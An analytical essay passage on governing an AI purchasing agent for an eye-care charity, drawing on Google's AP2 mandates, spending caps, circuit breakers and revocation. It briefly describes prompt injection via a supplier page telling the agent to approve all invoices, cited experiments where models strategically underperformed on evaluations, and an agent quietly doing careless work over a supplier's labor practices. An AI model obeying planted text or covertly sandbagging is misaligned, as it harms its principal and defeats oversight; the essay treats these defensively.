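Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns some of these clauses into digital documents that a user signs and a seller can verify. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be present for a purchase signs two "open" mandates beforehand. The checkout mandate limits what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate limits how it may pay. Once the agent has filled a cart, it signs "closed" versions for that purchase. The merchant checks the cart against the open checkout mandate. The company that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet provider, checks the payment. Ordinary code has to do this checking, so the agent can't persuade the checker to make an exception.

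Suppose the director wants 400 pairs of reading glasses. The checkout mandate names two acceptable models and two wholesalers, and the payment mandate sets a maximum of $2,000. The agent buys 400 pairs of one of the models at $4.50 each, for a total of $1,800. The order passes every check even though the charity already has 600 unopened pairs in its storeroom.

Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that for such a purchase, banks and regulators need to know what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Signed mandates can show all of this, and other bodies are working on similar records. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what the consumer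 authorized. But a record of what the director authorized can't show whether the charity needed more glasses.

AP2's constraints are meant to limit the damage when an agent makes "poor purchase decisions". The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every language model as a potential attacker, because nobody can yet reliably prevent prompt injection, in which planted text hijacks an agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that AP2 can't verify how well an agent did its work. It also has no built-in way to hold a payment until the buyer is satisfied or to reverse one afterwards. The charity could get some of that protection by buying from wholesalers who accept payment after delivery.

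AP2 lets anyone define new constraints, and one that blocked orders when stock exceeded 300 pairs would have caught this mistake. But AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires verifiers to treat any constraint they don't recognize as failed. This default is safe, but it means most shops would refuse the charity's orders until they supported the new constraint. It would be simpler for the charity to check stock on its own computers before the agent signs anything.

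A year of purchasing also needs authority that AP2 doesn't fully provide yet. A payment mandate can cover repeated payments, but the rule that lists permitted items covers only one checkout, to prevent duplicate orders. A director who wants 100 pairs of glasses each quarter would have to sign four times. With 400 orders a year, the director would have to sign 400 times, approving each order as a client approves each trade in an advisory service.

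### A purpose without a common unit

An investment manager can compare almost any two choices in money, but the charity's agent has to weigh fares against things like an optician's fatigue. If the charity values staff time at $30 an hour, a flight that is $90 cheaper but four hours longer costs $120 in staff time, so the agent should book the more expensive one. If a lost clinic day costs $2,000, a flight that raises the chance of missing one by five percentage points carries an extra expected cost of $100.

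The charity can therefore create a rough common unit by giving the agent a short list of such values. It shouldn't assign a value to everything, though. If the director never wants staff to travel alone late at night, the mandate should make that a hard limit, because otherwise a large enough saving would justify such a trip. Investors have the same problem with moral objections, as with the client who refused to own anything contrary to Catholic teaching.

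Tomašev and colleagues suggest splitting a task until someone can verify each part. For example, "arrive by 8 p.m." is easier to check than "book sensible travel". But the whole task can still fail when every part succeeds. If the task is to set up an eye clinic, the optician and the glasses could both arrive on time but in different towns. Someone still has to check whether the clinic opened with everything it needed.

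*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* offers a way to score the agent against the purpose as a whole. In simpler notation:

agency loss = V(best authorized action) − V(action taken)

V is the value of an action under the mandate. An evaluator has to calculate it using evidence beyond the agent's own estimates, since an agent that never looked in the storeroom would rate its own order highly. Suppose the best action was to buy no glasses, which has a value of zero. If the charity will eventually use the new glasses, but the wait reduces their value to $1,500, buying them has a value of $1,500 − $1,800, or −$300, so the agency loss is $300.

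The formula is useful only after the charity has decided what its results are worth, so it can't replace the list of values. The paper also proposes that an agent choosing between two adequate actions should prefer the one that costs less, changes less and leaves less for others to deal with. That would be a good default for a purchasing agent. Without it, the agent could fill the storeroom and still stay within budget.

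### Permitted acts and enforced boundaries

An investment firm's software can block a forbidden trade before it reaches the market, but a sentence in an AI agent's instructions can't block the agent's actions. Suppose a company tests an agent's hacking skills on a computer that someone has connected to the internet by mistake, and tells the agent that everything it can reach is part of a simulation. An agent that believes this could break into a stranger's systems. A more careful agent might notice signs that the target is real, but it would have only its own judgment to stop it.

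In this example, the description of the boundary is false and the people in charge haven't noticed. The statement "The agent can only email suppliers" would also be false if the agent had the password to the director's mailbox.

The charity should instead give the agent a separate mailbox that can send only to approved addresses, a calendar it can read but not edit, and a card that works only at certain kinds of merchant. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* argues that an agent that might be compromised can't be the only authority over its own limits, so the charity has to put these controls where the agent can't bypass them. The paper also requires that authority never grow as one agent passes work to another. If the purchasing agent uses a second agent to find hotels, that agent doesn't need the budget for eye drops. AP2 doesn't yet cover delegation between agents, so the charity's own software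 would have to enforce this.

An approved list of addresses limits whom the agent can email but not what it can promise. The agent could still tell a wholesaler on the list that the charity will buy 5,000 pairs next year. The charity could add a line to every message saying that only a signed order commits it to buy. That would probably prevent most misunderstandings, though a lawyer might find exceptions.

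Planted instructions are another risk. A supplier's web page might include text saying that the agent must approve all future invoices. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* would count text as an instruction only if it comes from an authenticated source with authority over the agent. The agent could then treat the web page as a reason to distrust the supplier. Models don't always make this distinction, which is another reason for the card limits.

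### Caps and the running total

Spending caps carry over better than any other part of the mandate. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists constraints on the amount of each payment, the payee, the dates, the frequency of payments, and the total budget. The budget constraint works only if somebody keeps a running total. In investing, the custodian's record covers everything the manager holds for the client. If the charity gives each of two digital wallets a $200,000 budget, the agent could spend $400,000, because neither wallet has a record of spending through the other. The charity should use one wallet or divide the budget between the two.

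Separate caps for each supplier can cause a similar problem. If the agent may spend $2,000 a month with each of ten suppliers, it can spend $20,000 in total, and adding an eleventh raises this to $22,000 even though nobody changed a cap. To address this, software from the payments company Dakota requires an overall ceiling whenever a customer adds a payee. Swapping one payee for another also counts as an addition, because the new one starts with an unspent budget. Removing a payee doesn't require a ceiling, since it can only reduce what the agent may spend.

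Even a perfect spending cap doesn't limit the harm a purchase can do. An investor who doesn't borrow can't lose more than the amount invested, but a $40 batch of contaminated eye drops could blind several patients. AP2's documentation describes the worst-case impact as "strictly bounded", which is fair for the payment but not for what happens when the charity uses the product. For medical supplies, a list of licensed suppliers gives much more protection than a low price limit, and the charity would still need insurance.

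### Who keeps an independent record?

A custodian makes it hard for an investment manager to steal the client's money or falsify a report. A separate wallet can do part of this job for the charity, because it holds the card details and releases a payment only after checking the mandate. But AP2 lets one company play several or all of the roles. The company that provides the agent could also run the wallet and the screen on which the director approves mandates. The charity should keep at least the wallet separate, for the same reason that the endowment uses an outside custodian.

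Goods need a different check. A clinic nurse can count what arrives, and a bookkeeper can compare that count with the order and the invoice before paying. The agent can't falsify the nurse's count, so in this respect the charity may be better placed than an investor in a fund of unlisted companies, who often has to accept the fund's own valuation.

Nobody can hold the charity's reputation in custody, and personal information is nearly as hard to hold. The agent may need passport numbers to book flights, and if it sends them to a fraudulent website, nobody can get them back. AP2 avoids this problem with cards by keeping the card number away from the shopping agent. A travel service could do the same with passports by filling in the numbers itself after the agent has chosen a flight. There is no such workaround for an angry email to a hospital. The charity can keep an exact copy, but the copy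 only proves what the agent sent.

### Finding a benchmark

No index tracks the price of running eye clinics. The charity can make a rough one by working out what last year's purchases would cost at this year's prices. If they would cost $206,000 and the agent spends $195,000, it has saved about 5%. The charity must adjust the $206,000 if the number of patients changes, and the comparison will make the agent look better than it is if last year's buyer was careless.

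For a second opinion, a member of staff could get an independent quote on a random sample of orders before seeing the agent's price. This may give an answer surprisingly quickly. Suppose the agent saves 4% on average, and the saving on individual orders has a standard deviation of 20%. With n orders, the t-statistic for the average saving is:

t = 4% ÷ (20% ÷ √n) = 0.2 × √n

The agent needs 100 orders, or about three months, to reach a t-statistic of 2. An investment manager with an information ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years. Staff can evaluate the agent sooner because it makes hundreds of small decisions that they can compare one by one. The orders have to be reasonably independent, and the quotes have to be for equivalent goods. Even then, the test measures only whether the agent buys cheaply, so the 400 pairs of glasses that the charity didn't need would score well.

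The charity also has no daily price for what it has bought. Investors in property and unlisted companies have the same problem and often wait years for a sale to show the true value, but the charity finds out at the next clinic. If nurses report every shortage, the director can set a rule, such as investigating when three of the last 20 clinics lacked something important. Suppose such shortages normally occur at 5% of clinics, but a poor agent raises that to 15%. After 20 clinics, or about ten weeks, the rule will flag the poor agent about 60% of the time and raise a false alarm about a normal one 8% of the time.

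### Reports and hidden effort

A complete list of orders and prices doesn't show how hard the agent looked for a better deal. An agent that compared 30 hotels and one that stopped after two could both write the same sentence saying they had searched the market.

Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading language models strategically underperformed on evaluations. These were controlled settings, so they don't show how often an agent would do this in ordinary work.

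In economic models of delegation, managers avoid effort because they dislike it and the client can't see how hard they work. An AI agent may hold back for other reasons, but the principal still gets poor work and a report that doesn't show the problem. A purchasing agent might do a careless job because it disapproved of a supplier's labor practices, or because its provider had limited the computing time for each order.

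A tester could look for this much as they would for a bias towards in-house funds, by giving the agent matched orders and changing only what it is told about the supplier. The charity could hardly run this test itself. Suppose the agent finds the best available price for 90% of orders from suppliers it approves of, but only 84% of orders from the rest. A tester would need about 250 independent orders of each kind to distinguish these rates with a t-statistic of 2, more than the charity places in a year. The agent's provider or an outside laboratory could run the test for thousands of customers at once.

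Reading the agent's explanations is a weaker check. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what is happening inside it. After the agent has finished its orders, the charity could choose 20 a year at random and ask a staff member to repeat the whole search for each. Public ratings might help the charity choose an agent, although an agent can inflate its rating by accepting only easy work.

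The mandate should also let the agent refuse a task openly. A human investment manager can resign over an instruction, and few clients would prefer one who stayed and quietly did a bad job. If the purchasing agent objects to a supplier and says so, the director can find another supplier or place the order personally.

### When should the agent ask first?

Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as financial trades. A trade is irreversible in that the other side won't cancel it, but an investor who regrets buying a large company's shares can usually sell them within minutes at a small loss. The endowment's $900,000 investment in a fund with a seven-year lock-up was much harder to undo. Likewise, the charity can return unopened glasses, but it can't return a used train ticket or take back an email.

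The agent can sometimes pay to keep its options open. Suppose a refundable fare costs $260 and a non-refundable one costs $200. With a chance p that the charity cancels the trip, the refundable fare has the lower expected cost when:

260 × (1 − p) < 200, so p > 23%

If staff cancel 15% of trips, the cheaper ticket is the better choice. But if a new agent also books the wrong trip 10% of the time, the chance that the charity will need a refund rises to 1 − 0.85 × 0.90, or 23.5%, which is just enough to justify the refundable fare. The charity could therefore require refundable bookings at first and relax the rule once the agent has proved accurate.

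For other purchases, the agent can ask the director. This is worthwhile when:

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance the agent is making a mistake, L is what the mistake would cost, d is the chance the director would spot it, and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose an interruption costs $10 and the director would spot 80% of mistakes. For a $500 order with a 2% chance of a mistake, asking is worth 0.02 × $500 × 0.8, or $8, so the agent should go ahead. For a $2,000 eye scanner with a 5% chance of a mistake, asking is worth $80, so it should ask.

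This calculation assumes that the director keeps paying attention. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests begin to approve them without reading. If the director spots only 5% of mistakes after months of trivial questions, even asking about the scanner is worth only $5 and is no longer worthwhile.

AP2 lets other parties bring the user back into a decision. A merchant can demand confirmation if it isn't sure it can meet the request, for example because the mandate doesn't name a specific product. A verifier that can't evaluate a constraint can also send the decision back to the user. These rules help when somebody notices a problem. To catch misunderstandings that the agent hasn't noticed, AP2 has it restate what it thinks the user wants before the user signs, which might remind the user of something they left out.

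The people most likely to notice some mistakes are outside the charity and have no say in the mandate. An agent could ask 500 small sellers for quotes to save $50. If each spends 20 minutes replying, they lose about 167 hours in total. Investment mandates can also leave out people they affect, such as the neighbors of a polluting factory, but an ordinary share purchase rarely takes up a stranger's time. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* allows an action only if it respects the hard limits of every party that can bind the agent, including outside authorities such as regulators. Small sellers usually can't bind the agent, so the charity would have to protect them in its own mandate. It could limit the agent to five requests per purchase and put a human contact in every message. Sellers could then complain to a person, and the director would have a source of information that the agent doesn't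 control.

### Machine speed and shared mistakes

A human buyer who misunderstands the budget might place a few bad orders before a colleague notices, but software could place all 400 of the year's orders in one night. Under the $3,000 daily cap, an agent that goes wrong at the start of a three-day weekend can spend at most $9,000, or 4.5% of the budget, before anyone returns to the office. AP2's standard constraints include a total budget and a minimum gap between payments but no daily total, so the charity would need another tool to enforce the daily cap, such as Dakota's cap on spending within a time window.

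Checks can be as fast as the agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers, which cancel an agent's permissions as soon as a monitoring system detects suspicious behavior. Trading firms use similar devices and also have difficulty deciding what counts as suspicious. A breaker that stopped the agent whenever it placed ten orders in an hour might interrupt a sensible day of booking travel for a conference. Since a pause does little harm and usually ends in a quick phone call, the charity can set the breaker to trip fairly easily, except in the days just before a clinic.

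Speed is more dangerous when many customers use the same agent. Suppose 1,000 charities each have a 1% chance per month of a $2,000 mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about ten charities will lose money in an average month, and a provider with $200,000 in reserve can easily compensate them. If all the agents are copies that fail together, there is a 99% chance of no mistakes and a 1% chance of 1,000 mistakes costing $2 million in total. The average loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the provider may go bankrupt just when every customer needs compensation.

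Investors know this problem from crowded trades, in which many funds hold similar positions and all try to sell at once. With copies, though, a provider that finds the fault can correct it for everyone the same day. Tomašev and colleagues still warn against relying on a few underlying models. The charity could use a different company's model for its own checks, which would help if the two models don't share a weakness. It can do little about the other 999 charities, so limiting the total risk is a job for providers, insurers and regulators.

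### Expiry and withdrawal

The software for ending an agent's authority already looks practical. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a digital credential that lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates. The credential then expires automatically, and the owner can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent enough time for its task, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour.

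Payment authority that lasts an hour is long enough to buy a pair of shoes but too short to run clinics for a year. The charity could keep a one-year policy and renew the agent's payment authority each month, releasing about $16,700 at a time. If the director forgets to renew it, the agent stops spending. That is usually safer than letting it continue, but a clinic might run out of eye drops, so the system should remind the director a week before each renewal is due.

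*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes between revoking a mandate, which ends the agent's authority, and shutting the agent down, which ends its operation. The director can revoke the mandate, but the company that runs the agent may be the only one able to shut it down. The director should therefore set the wallet to refuse payments, much as the endowment's trustees would instruct their custodian to do, and also close the agent's mailbox. Tomašev and colleagues add that revocation must reach every agent to which the first has passed work.

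Some commitments will continue after the mandate ends. The charity still has to honor hotel bookings and may have to pay for orders already on their way, and a supplier who hasn't heard of the change could accept another order from the agent in good faith. The charity needs to keep its own current list of open orders and supplier contacts for the director. When an investor changes managers, the portfolio stays with the custodian, but a charity that drops its agent could lose what the agent learned over a year about which hotels are safe and which wholesalers deliver late.

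Somebody must also be able to take over from the agent. Tomašev and colleagues worry that people will lose skills they no longer use, and suggest giving them some tasks an agent could do more efficiently. If nobody at the charity has bought anything for a year, the director may hesitate to dismiss even a bad agent. Repeating 20 searches a year would keep at least one staff member in practice.
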